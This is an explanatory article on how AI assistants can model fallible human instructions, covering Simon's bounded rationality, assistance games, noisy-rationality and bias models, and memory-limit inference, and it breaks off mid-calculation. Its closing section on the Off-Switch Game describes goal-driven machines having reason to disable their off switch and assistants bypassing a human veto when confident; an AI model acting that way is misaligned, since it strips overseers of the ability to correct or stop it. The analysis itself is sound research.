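# Imperfect human instructions and what an AI assistant must assume about the people who give them

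## Fallible people and assistants that must guess what they want

An AI assistant is a computer system that acts on a person's behalf, for example by booking flights, editing files, answering mail or, if it runs a robot, fetching a cup from the kitchen. People direct it mostly in ordinary words, and they make mistakes. They forget to mention a condition that matters to them, misjudge how likely a delay is, or ask for a step that works against their own goal. An assistant that follows every instruction to the letter carries out these mistakes. But if it ignores any instruction it judges mistaken, it will sometimes judge wrongly, and the person can no longer steer it. Since the 2000s, researchers in AI and robotics have studied what an assistant should do between these extremes, drawing on older research in economics and psychology about how people decide.

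The *principal* is the person who gives the instructions and whose aims the assistant should serve. Economists use the same word for an employer who hires someone to act for them. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns each outcome or act a number for how much the principal wants it. For a traveller, it might give a high number to arriving before a wedding starts and a lower one to arriving during the dinner, and subtract something for every hundred euros spent. People don't consult such a rule before buying a ticket, but researchers use the idea because it lets them describe what someone wants separately from what they do. A *policy* is a rule that says what someone does, or with what probability, in each situation. Two travellers with identical reward functions can have different policies because one checks for rail strikes and the other forgets to.

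### Bounded rationality

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the textbook economic account of choice assumes a person with complete information about the options, perfect foresight of where each one leads, and the means to work out which is best. The forgetful traveller does not fit this description. The American social scientist Herbert Simon, who received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 1978, spent most of his career replacing it with a more plausible one.

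Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) lists what the textbook account of rational choice requires of a person: a definite value for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those values, and either certainty about what each option leads to or definite probabilities for its outcomes. Simon knew of no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. Chess shows why they could hardly do so. By his rough estimate, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, from the middle of a game. A player can manage by examining fewer than a hundred, looking only for a line that ends in a clearly won position and dropping a candidate move after finding that the opponent has a good reply.

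Simon called choice of this kind *bounded rationality*. His entry in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, *Rationality, bounded* (2008), defines it as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and computing capacity. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), traces these limits to three sources: people do not know all their options, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate all the consequences. So they search until they find something good enough, which Simon called *satisficing*. In his 1955 example, a person selling a house settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer above it. Suppose that offer is $16,000. The seller would still have preferred $25,000, but had to answer each offer before the next arrived. An observer might wrongly conclude from the sale that the seller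 did not care about the other $9,000, and an assistant that learns from behaviour can make the same mistake.

The theory applies to intelligent people too. The chess figures hold for grandmasters, and a shortcut is often the sensible choice when thinking takes time and effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone who must bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the ideal theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Simon counted very little behaviour as irrational. The historian of economics Floris Heukelom, in *What Simon Says* (2006), reads him as saying that people act irrationally only when they knowingly pick a worse route to their own goal, such as driving from Los Angeles to New York when speed is all that matters and they know the plane is faster. Someone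 who drives because they have never heard of the flight acts rationally on what they know.

The economist Gary Becker, as Simon noted in the lecture, called any deviation from utility maximisation irrational, which included what Simon called bounded rationality. The disagreement is partly about a word, but Simon's usage preserves the idea that people act for reasons, which an assistant needs. In *Rationality in Psychology and Economics* (1986), Simon wrote that everyone agrees that "people have reasons for what they do", whether they reason well or badly. An act done for reasons carries information about the person's aims even when the reasoning went wrong, whereas a purely random act would carry none.

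Malice concerns what someone wants, while bounded rationality concerns how well they pursue it, so a cruel plan may contain no errors. People can also look hostile when they only see a problem differently. Simon first saw this in Milwaukee in the mid-1930s, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. Their managers seemed to agree on the goals, and Simon found no sign of empire-building, yet they fought constantly over money. One thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the other thought of it as a place for children to play under adult guidance. Neither could measure what moving a dollar from maintenance to supervision would achieve.

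### The assistance game

An assistant that serves such people has to work towards a reward function it cannot see. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, a 2007 conference paper by Alan Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, presents an early mathematical model of this situation. Its intended uses ranged from organising office tasks to helping people with dementia. In the model, a person pursues a goal, and an assistant observes the person, estimates the goal and picks actions that keep the overall cost low. The longer journal version by Fern and colleagues (2014) keeps the same structure. In both versions, the person's policy is a fixed part of the assistant's environment.

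Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a player instead. The title refers to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches behaviour and works back to the reward function that would explain it. Later researchers call the new model an *assistance game*. It is a cooperative game for two. At the start, chance draws a situation and a set of numbers θ that fixes the principal's reward function. The principal sees θ. The assistant sees only the situation, though both players know the probabilities from which chance drew θ. At every step both observe the current situation, each chooses an act and sees the other's, and both receive the same reward. They look for the pair of policies that makes the expected total as large as possible:

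$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,\,a^{P}_t,\,a^{A}_t;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here *s* is the situation at time *t*, the two *a*'s are the acts of the principal and the assistant, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In some versions the players take turns. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) simplifies each round. The principal sees their own preference and acts, the assistant sees the act but not the preference and responds, and both receive the same reward.

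Because the reward is shared, the assistant serves the principal's wants without acquiring them. If someone goes to the coffee machine every morning, the assistant should learn to make them coffee, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it does not need to want coffee itself. The shared reward also distinguishes the game from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which the agent has its own desires and the principal must design incentives to account for them. In an assistance game, the only difficulty is missing information about θ. This is a large idealisation, because the game assumes that the assistant pursues the principal's reward and does not explain how to build such an assistant.

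Even so, the game is hard to play well, because two players with identical aims still have to agree on what each act will mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by proving that some best pair of policies depends only on the current situation and the assistant's *belief*, meaning the probabilities it currently assigns to the possible values of θ, so the players can ignore the rest of the interaction's history. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that no fast learning method can guarantee more than about 63% of what the best pair of policies would earn, unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false.

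A best pair of policies also requires the principal to play their half perfectly, which the house seller and the Milwaukee managers would probably not do. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes that requirement. Its method for solving the game assumes that the principal has full information, including θ, but not that they act on it rationally. So a principal can know exactly what they want and still order the wrong thing, and the assistant has to allow for that when it interprets the order.

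### What an order reveals

The assistant interprets the principal's actions by *Bayesian updating*. It begins with a probability for each thing the principal might want. When the principal acts, the assistant multiplies each probability by how likely a person who wanted that thing would be to act that way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. These likelihoods come from a model of the person, which the assistant can't get from observing a single act.

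A puzzle by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same structure. A cab causes an accident at night in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and in tests the witness names the colour correctly 80% of the time. Most people put the chance that the cab was Blue at 80%. Updating gives a probability of 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 that the cab was Blue and correctly named, and 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 that it was Green and misnamed, so the chance that it was Blue is 0.12 out of 0.29, or 41%. Some critics replied that the answer depends on a theory of how witnesses testify, which the puzzle does not supply. An instruction is also testimony, because the person giving it reports what they want.

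If an assistant starts out 80% confident that its principal prefers tea to coffee, and the principal orders coffee, the right drink to bring depends on how often the assistant assumes people order the drink they prefer.

| | People order what they prefer 90% of the time | People order what they prefer 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea, orders coffee | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
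| Prefers coffee, orders coffee | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Belief in tea after the order | 0.08 / 0.26 = 31% | 0.32 / 0.44 = 73% |
| Better drink to bring | Coffee | Tea |

The order and the assistant's starting belief are the same in both columns. Only the model of error differs, and that changes which drink the assistant brings. If a wrong drink is equally bad either way, the choice switches at a reliability of 80%, where the order exactly cancels the starting belief. Below that, the assistant brings tea whatever the principal says. This seems absurd for drinks, since few people are that unreliable about what they like in the morning, but less so for someone choosing between two insurance policies without having read the terms.

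Suppose an assistant correctly estimates that its principal wants tea 80% of the time. If it always brings tea, it will be right 80% of the time, and if it follows every order, it will be right as often as the principal's orders are. Always bringing tea therefore helps a principal who orders correctly 60% of the time and harms one who does so 90% of the time. The assistant cannot tell from one order which of the two it is serving, so it may assume the wrong one.

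Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed the effect of this assumption in a simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid to show it which places were valuable, and the robot then moved on its own. One setting, which plays the role of the rationality parameter β in the standard formula for human error, controlled how close to optimal the robot expected the demonstration to be. At zero, the robot treated the route as random and learned nothing from it. At a very high setting, the robot expected only the best route. Many reward functions share a best route, so the person could not show the robot which one was theirs. The robot lost the least reward at a setting in between. The simulated person was an algorithm built to teach, so the result is about the mathematics of inference and does not show which setting would suit real people.

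An assistant that works alongside the principal must also treat only the principal's words and actions, not its own, as evidence of what the principal wants, as *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) explains. If the assistant has put the kettle on because it expects an order for tea, the hot kettle is not evidence that anyone wants tea.

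A single reliability figure also leaves out why someone orders the wrong drink, and the reason can change what help is worth giving. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant for users with limited memory. It estimates the user's limits as it goes, and at each point it does nothing, hints at an action or gives a memory hint, weighing the benefit of intervening against the drawbacks. Designers must first decide how to represent such different kinds of error, then what the assistant should do once it has a model of them. The tea example allowed only two acts, but a real assistant can also ask, wait, or follow an order it suspects is a mistake. The assistant that brought tea overrode an order because its own guess was more reliable than the principal's word, which raises the question of whether an assistant must be more rational than the principal to help.

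## Kinds of human error and how to write them as models

The same mistake can have different causes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) discusses a doctoral student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An assistant that manages the student's calendar would need to know what went wrong, and there are at least five possibilities.

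A student might miss a paper deadline for several reasons. One is a *random slip*, an error that leans no particular way, such as uploading the wrong file when on most days they would have uploaded the right one. A *systematic bias* leans the same way each time, so it does not average out over many observations. For example, people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, and a student who does this will probably be late with the next paper too. A student with a *false belief*, such as thinking the deadline was a week later, may plan perfectly well given that belief. With *limited computation or memory*, a student might fail to work out a schedule for four projects at once, or forget that a co-author would be away in the last week. Finally, a student with an *unsettled preference* may never have decided whether the paper was worth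 finishing. In that case, missing the deadline may not be an error at all, because the student had no fixed aim.

*Limited or Biased* (2022) models investors in financial markets and sorts their errors into random errors, which it calls bounded, and systematic deviations, which it calls biased. Simon's concept of bounded rationality is much broader. These two categories are enough to describe the pattern of mistakes in a dataset, but an assistant also needs to know the cause. A confirmation prompt could help a student who uploads the wrong files, but not one who is mistaken about the date.

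### Cases that look alike

Shah and colleagues point out that the same missed deadline could come from a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Treating the delay as random error gives no reason to prefer either explanation. New information can help distinguish a false belief from a bias. Telling the student the right date corrects a false belief about it, but the planning fallacy can persist after any number of missed deadlines.

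Poor memory and false belief are harder to separate because poor memory can cause false belief. In an example from *More Than Irrational*, a person looking for a misplaced phone checks several places that seem irrelevant because their memory has faded and they are wrong about where it is. Someone whose housemate had moved the phone could search just as oddly. Telling either person where the phone is would help, but the forgetful person may forget and need to be told again.

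Limited computation can look like impatience. Shah and colleagues simulated an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, so it walks to a small reward nearby without considering a larger one further away. An impatient person who has seen both rewards might take the same path. Pointing out the larger reward should change the agent's path but not the impatient person's. Occasionally the path alone rules out a fully rational planner. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) describes a maze in which planning only a few steps ahead produces routes that no reward function would make optimal.

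A slip and an unsettled preference can both lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose someone picks one flat on Monday and another on Tuesday. If Tuesday's choice was a slip, they will want to take it back. If they simply like the flats equally, a small discount on either should settle the choice. But some people will still be unable to say which flat is better, even with the discount. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a *preferential gap*, in which a person neither prefers one option nor considers the two equally good. Their example is a person choosing between a democratic country where they run a severe risk of poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

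All these checks involve telling or offering the person something. An assistant that can only watch may never learn which explanation is right, and Shah and colleagues cite a proof that even unlimited data is not enough without further assumptions.

### The noisy-rationality formula

Most work on learning from people starts with random slips, because one short formula handles them. It gives the probability that a person picks option *c* from the options available:

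$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta\,U(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta\,U(c')}}$$

*U(c)* is the reward the person expects from *c* under their own reward function, and β is the rationality parameter. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every option so that the probabilities sum to one.

Take two options worth 3 and 1, with β = 1. The better one gets e³ ≈ 20.1 and the worse one gets e¹ ≈ 2.7, so the person picks the better one 20.1 times out of 22.8, or 88% of the time. With β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, with β = 0.5 the figure is 73%, and with β = 2 it is 98%. Only the difference in value matters, so options worth 103 and 101 also give 88%. Errors become rarer as the stakes grow. If the options are worth 30 and 10 and β is still 1, the person errs less than once in 400 million choices. (The number β has no meaning apart from the scale of *U*, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling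 β.)

The formula came from psychology and economics. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one item over another should not depend on what else is on offer, and the formula follows this rule. In the example the odds are about 7.4 to 1, whatever else the person could choose. The rule can lead to wrong predictions when two options are the same. Adding a second copy of the worse option lowers the better one's predicted share from 88% to 79%, even though the person has no real new alternative.

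In Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden credits Luce and the earlier researchers Thurstone and Marschak for the ideas behind his multinomial logit models of choice between separate alternatives. These models have the same mathematical form, but McFadden explained the probabilities by differences in taste. Because tastes vary, a change in cost moves some people from one alternative to another and leaves the rest where they were. On that reading, 88% can mean that 88 people in a hundred prefer the first option and nobody has made a mistake. AI researchers usually take the same number to mean that one person errs 12% of the time. An assistant that learned β from a crowd would confuse the two if it treated a customer with unusual tastes as unreliable.

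AI researchers call the formula Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics, and they use it for reasons besides its age. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from Simon's satisficing. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this fact, the noisy-rationality formula has the maximum entropy, which means that it assumes the least beyond the fact itself. In the example above, the average shortfall is 12% of 2, or about 0.24. The paper concludes that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, but this depends on reducing satisficing to an average loss. The house seller who takes the first offer above $15,000 follows a definite rule, and the sale depends on the order in which the offers arrive, which the formula leaves out.

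Another derivation treats thinking as something a person pays for. *Decision, Inference, and Information* reviews models in which people trade the value of an outcome against the effort of deliberating or of departing from a default, and these trade-offs produce noisy choice. In the simplest version the person picks probabilities *p* to maximise

$$\sum_c p(c)\,U(c)\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_c p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

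where *q* is what they would do without thinking. If *q* gives every option the same chance, the solution is the noisy-rationality formula. Here 1/β is the price of deliberation, so a tired or hurried person has a lower β.

### What one number cannot express

The formula always makes the best option the most likely one, so it cannot describe a person who usually picks a worse option because of a bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An assistant that uses the formula will conclude that this person values smoking, and may predict their behaviour very well while being wrong about what they want.

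More data makes this worse. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that option A is worth 3 and B is worth 1, or the reverse. With β = 1, its confidence that A is worth more rises to 88% after the person chooses A once and 98% after they choose it twice, because the formula treats each choice as a separate draw. If the person is biased towards A, the second choice repeats the same mistake and gives almost no new evidence. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the formula cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover an unknown reward. The paper proposes a model that assigns probabilities to whole policies, so an odd choice raises the predicted chance that the person will make it again. This model predicted people's behaviour better in the paper's experiments.

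Using a single β also treats a person as equally reliable everywhere. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant with a function β(*s*) of the situation *s*, so the same person can be modeled as reliable in their own kitchen and very unreliable with insurance policies. The best option is still the most likely choice in every situation.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

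Choices with later consequences need a model of planning, and the standard one is the Bellman equation. It defines the value of being in a situation, *V(s)*, by way of the situations that could come next:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

For each act *a*, a perfect planner lists the situations *s′* that could follow and the probability of each. For each situation, it adds the immediate reward *R* to the value of continuing from *s′*, multiplied by γ. It then averages these totals, weighted by probability, and chooses the act with the highest average. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) catalogued errors by changing one part of this calculation at a time.

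| Part of the equation | Change | Error it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over acts | Choose noisily, with reliability β | Random slips |
| Transition probabilities | Raise each to a power *n* and rescale | Illusion of control |
| Transition probabilities | Give more weight to good (or bad) outcomes | Optimism (or pessimism) |
| Rewards | Compress large amounts, multiply losses by *c* | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
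| Sum of present and future | Count the most intense moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting | Lower γ, stop after *h* steps, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness, temptation |

The example of a traveller going to a wedding shows how the changes work. One train has a tight connection, which holds 60% of the time. If it holds, the traveller arrives before the ceremony, worth 10, and if it fails they miss everything, worth 0. A slower direct train always arrives during dinner, worth 6.5. The train with the connection is worth 6 on average, so a perfect planner takes the direct one. A noisy planner with β = 1 takes the direct train only 62% of the time, because the difference in value is small.

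Someone under the illusion of control overestimates the probability of the likelier outcome. With *n* = 2, the 60% becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69%, so the connection seems worth 6.9 and the traveller gambles. An optimist also gambles. In the formula of Chan and colleagues, an optimist multiplies each probability by *e* raised to ω times the value of the outcome, and ω = 0.1 turns 60% into 80%. The two travellers would choose differently if the connection held only 45% of the time. The illusion of control would then lower the estimate to 40%, because missing the train is now the likelier outcome, and this traveller would take the direct train. Optimism would raise the estimate to 69%, so the optimist would still gamble.

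Changing the rewards can produce excessive caution. Chan and colleagues, following Kahneman and Tversky, replace a gain of *r* with log(1 + *r*), and do the same to losses before multiplying them by *c*. Suppose the connection now holds 80% of the time. Its expected reward is 80% of 10, or 8, which is more than the slow train's 6.5, so the traveller should take it. But the logarithm shrinks 10 to 2.40 and 6.5 to 2.01. The expected reward of the connection then comes to 80% of 2.40, or 1.92, which is less than 2.01, so this traveller still takes the slow train.

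*Human irrationality* defines an irrational person as someone whose planner does worse than the optimum for at least one reward function. Under this definition, a bias can be harmless in many situations. If dinner were worth 3, the optimist and the perfect planner would buy the same ticket, and an assistant watching that purchase would learn nothing about the optimism.

The equation assumes that the planner knows the current situation, so it can't represent someone who is wrong about where they are or what has already happened. It also represents limited computation as a shorter horizon, *h*, which makes a person who can't see further ahead look much like one who doesn't care about what happens later. Chan and colleagues simulated how each error affects reward inference, and their results depend heavily on whether the assistant assumes the right kind of error.

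### $100 now or $110 tomorrow

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, some of them take the $100 instead of waiting one more day. The ordinary discount factor γ rules out this reversal because it multiplies value by the same amount for each day of delay, so anyone who prefers the $110 in advance still prefers it on day 30.

*Hyperbolic discounting* divides a reward's value by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 per day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same two sums are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. Any *k* above 0.1 per day produces this reversal. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a one-day delay matters much more when it starts today.

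What happens next depends on whether people know this about themselves. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with two simulated people who want lunch and prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop. Alice is *naive*: she expects to feel later as she does now. She takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut shop, and goes in. Beth is *sophisticated*: she foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In the model, both evaluate an act by

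$$EU_{d}(s,a)=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd}+\mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

and the difference lies in how they predict their own next act, *a′*. Alice predicts it as if she would still be looking from a distance, at delay *d* + 1. Beth predicts it at delay 0, which is how she will really see the choice when she gets there.

Neither route makes sense on the simpler account. If Alice wanted donuts, another donut shop was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have walked on. Beth's detour looks like a waste of time unless an observer considers the temptation she was avoiding.

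### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues turned this into an inference method. Their program considers many possible people, who differ in how much they value each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how noisy their choices are, their discount rate *k*, and their type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). It computes how likely each person would be to walk the observed route, then updates the probabilities as in the tea example, which had only one unknown.

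From Alice's route the program inferred that either her choices were very noisy or she was naive. If she was naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not by too much, since she gave in. When the map also contained a closed noodle shop, Beth's route had another possible explanation. She might have been heading there, believing it was open, and settled for the café. In a third test the program was given one person's two visits to the donut shop and one to the café, and it put the probability that this person preferred the café at 59%. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

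To check these conclusions, the researchers asked people to judge the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants who had seen the walker go to the café on other days gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 participants without this history wrote their own explanations. The program and the participants agreed on the three most plausible explanations for each route, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In the third, 50 participants saw the three lunches, and 54% (±7 points) inferred a preference for the café.

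That last result is close to an even split, so it is weak support for the café. It does show that many people don't simply count visits, which is what the standard method amounts to here. The larger problem is that the walkers were drawings on a small grid, and the experiments compared the program with the opinions of onlookers, who can be wrong about other people's motives. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard of comparison as a priority for later work.

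Also, the program could find only the errors that the researchers had listed, such as temptation. A longer list of known biases would help, but it would still miss any that nobody has written down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for a principle that could generate the list.

### Biases as good use of limited thinking

Their candidate is *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent errors come from using limited time and brainpower well. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental shortcut *h* as the one that maximises

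$$\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of thinking}]$$

among the shortcuts that a human brain can carry out. The cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. People do not solve this equation before each decision. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly done the work in advance and left people with simple rules.

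Satisficing fits the theory well, because stopping at a good enough option is correct whenever the likely gain from looking further isn't worth the effort.

Probability matching is a less obvious case. When one button pays off 70% of the time and another pays off 30%, many people press the first about 70% of the time, and so win 58% of the time when they could have won 70%. Lieder and Griffiths report an analysis in which people decide by imagining possible outcomes. If acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining an outcome once, it is best to imagine just one outcome before choosing, which produces probability matching. Higher stakes justify more thought, and in experiments people move towards always pressing the better button as the money increases. The noisy-rationality formula also makes errors rarer when more is at stake, but this account explains why and relates the error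 rate to how long a person had to think.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should put more weight on decisions that people made after longer deliberation, and that it can learn goals from failed plans if it accounts for the limits that led to the failure. There is some evidence from outside the laboratory that people think longer when it helps more. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* used a chess engine and a large set of online games, and found that players' move times track both the benefit of thinking further and the disadvantage of using more time.

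Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to tell how resource-rational people are. In one planning task, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time spent, but their individual steps agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. Most of the tasks studied are simple ones whose structure the experimenters know completely. People also need experience with consequences to adapt, and they lack it for rare decisions such as buying a house.

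A more serious difficulty is that researchers can use the theory to make almost any behaviour look optimal, even plainly irrational behaviour, if they are free to assume whatever mental limits they need. Lieder and Griffiths recommend measuring the limits separately, for instance with tests of working memory, but they concede that this is hard. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the problem evolution would have to solve to produce resource-rational minds is itself intractable, meaning that no method solves it in reasonable time for large cases. The theory therefore moves the intractable calculation from the person to evolution. People may still have decent shortcuts, but nobody can assume that they have the best ones.

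The theory is most useful to an assistant when it specifies a particular limit. Lieder and Griffiths note that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind could be disastrous for someone who can hold four, so the assistant has to find out which limit applies to the person it is helping.

### Estimating a memory limit during the interaction

*More Than Irrational* models forgetfulness this way. Its simulated users walk through a T-shaped maze. They start in a hallway, can go down to a room that contains an object such as a ball, and then have to walk to the end of the T that displays the same object. The sooner they arrive, the larger the reward. At every step, each memory of seeing the object has some probability, called the *decay rate*, of being lost. The users act almost optimally given what they still remember.

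With a memory decay rate of 0, the user steps down, sees the object and goes straight to the right end. At 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps, so the user stays near the object to see it several times. At 0.7, the user sets off, forgets, and goes back to check. At 1, looking is pointless and the user guesses immediately. Both the walk back and the immediate guess are sensible given the user's memory, though an observer who assumed random slips would see the first as noise and the second as carelessness.

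The assistant estimates the decay rate from the user's movements. It keeps several guesses about the rate and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the user currently remembers. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the estimates stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because those two rates produce similar behaviour. Across all runs, the average error had fallen by 90% after 45 moves and was about 0.009 after 100, on a scale from 0 to 1.

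The researchers then trained the assistant to help, with a small penalty for reminding users of what they had seen and a larger one for telling them where to go. The assistant rarely interfered with users whose decay rate was 0.3 or lower. It gave many more hints to users in the middle range, and its reminders often came just before the turn. It mostly gave directions to users at 0.9 or above, because they would have forgotten a reminder at once.

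All the users were simulated, and they forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed. The assistant also knew the maze and its correct end, so it had no doubt about the user's aim. The experiment shows that an assistant can estimate the size of a limit from behaviour when it already knows the limit's form. The researchers expect that an assistant would need a richer model of memory for real people.

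### When there is no settled preference to fall short of

All the models above give the person a reward function and explain why they fail to maximise it. These models don't fit a person with unsettled preferences, who has no single ranking to depart from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of decision-making. A person first judges the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security, then tries to weigh these judgements against each other, and finally chooses. When the weighing fails, the model leaves some pairs of options unranked. A designer can represent this incomplete ranking by giving each option a range of values or a separate score for each standard.

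The person choosing between the two countries must eventually pick one. An assistant with an ordinary reward function would treat that choice as evidence of how much freedom the person will trade for security, and apply the same rate to the next decision. But the person may have worked out the trade-off only because this decision forced them to, and could well weigh freedom and security differently next time without having made a mistake either time.

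## When an assistant should let a fallible person overrule it

Besides following the order or replacing it with its own guess, the assistant in the tea example could have announced its plan and given the principal a chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this option as a small game between a person and a robot with an off switch. Almost any machine with a goal has a reason to disable such a switch, because a machine that is off achieves nothing. As co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper works out when an assistant that pursues the principal's reward does better by leaving the switch alone.

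Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game applies whenever an assistant can leave a decision to a person, so the switch can stand for any veto. An assistant that drafts an email and waits for someone to press "send" is one example. Obeying an order that the person gives before the assistant has proposed anything is a related but separate problem.

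### Act, drop the plan or wait

Suppose an assistant has found a cheap flight that nobody can cancel or change later. Let *U* be what booking it is worth to the principal, on a scale where not booking counts as 0. The principal knows *U*. The assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- It can book at once, which yields *U*.
- It can drop the plan, which yields 0. In the original game the robot switches itself off.
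- It can propose the booking and wait. The principal then allows it, which yields *U*, or stops it, which yields 0.

Write π(*U*) for the probability that the principal allows an act worth *U*. Waiting is then worth the average of π(*U*)·*U* over the assistant's belief. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference between that and the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

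If Δ is positive, the assistant waits. If Δ is negative, the assistant books the flight if it expects the flight to be worth having, and otherwise drops the plan.

### Why waiting never hurts with a rational principal

A rational principal allows the booking when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is the larger of *U* and 0 every time. That number is never below *U* and never below 0, so its average can't be below the average of *U* or below 0 either:

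$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

So Δ is never negative, whatever the assistant believes, and it is positive if the assistant thinks the act could turn out either good or bad. Deferring to the principal improves on booking at once by the amount of harm the principal prevents, and on dropping the plan by the amount of good the principal allows. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the information is the principal's answer, which shows whether *U* is above or below zero before the assistant acts.

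The proof assumes that the answer depends on *U*. If a random event such as a lightning strike or a faulty switch determines the outcome instead, the act goes ahead with some fixed probability *p*, whatever its value. Waiting then yields *p* times the average of *U*. This lies between 0 and that average, so either not acting or acting without waiting is at least as good.

An assistant that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting for the principal's decision, even if the principal is rational. Its averages reduce to single numbers, so its incentive to wait becomes Δ = π(*U*)·*U* − max{*U*, 0}. For a positive *U*, this equals −*U* times the chance that the principal wrongly stops the act. For a negative *U*, it equals *U* times the chance that the principal wrongly allows it. (The original paper swaps these two cases.) Neither expression can be positive, and both equal zero only if the principal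 always decides correctly. The assistant therefore prefers not to wait unless the principal is perfect, in which case it is indifferent.

Even a small chance of a wrong refusal can make the assistant bypass the principal. If the assistant is sure that the flight is worth 10, and the principal wrongly refuses once in a thousand times, waiting loses 0.01 on average. The assistant books without waiting because the game has no penalty for bypassing the principal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that the robot could be penalized for disabling its switch, but leave that to later work. In this case, any penalty above 0.01 would make the assistant wait.

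### A principal who sometimes presses the wrong button

Suppose the flight is worth +10 if the principal's dates are firm and −20 if they are about to move the trip. The assistant thinks the dates are firm with probability 0.7. Booking at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The principal knows whether the dates are firm but answers notifications in a hurry, and with probability *e* presses the wrong button. Waiting is worth

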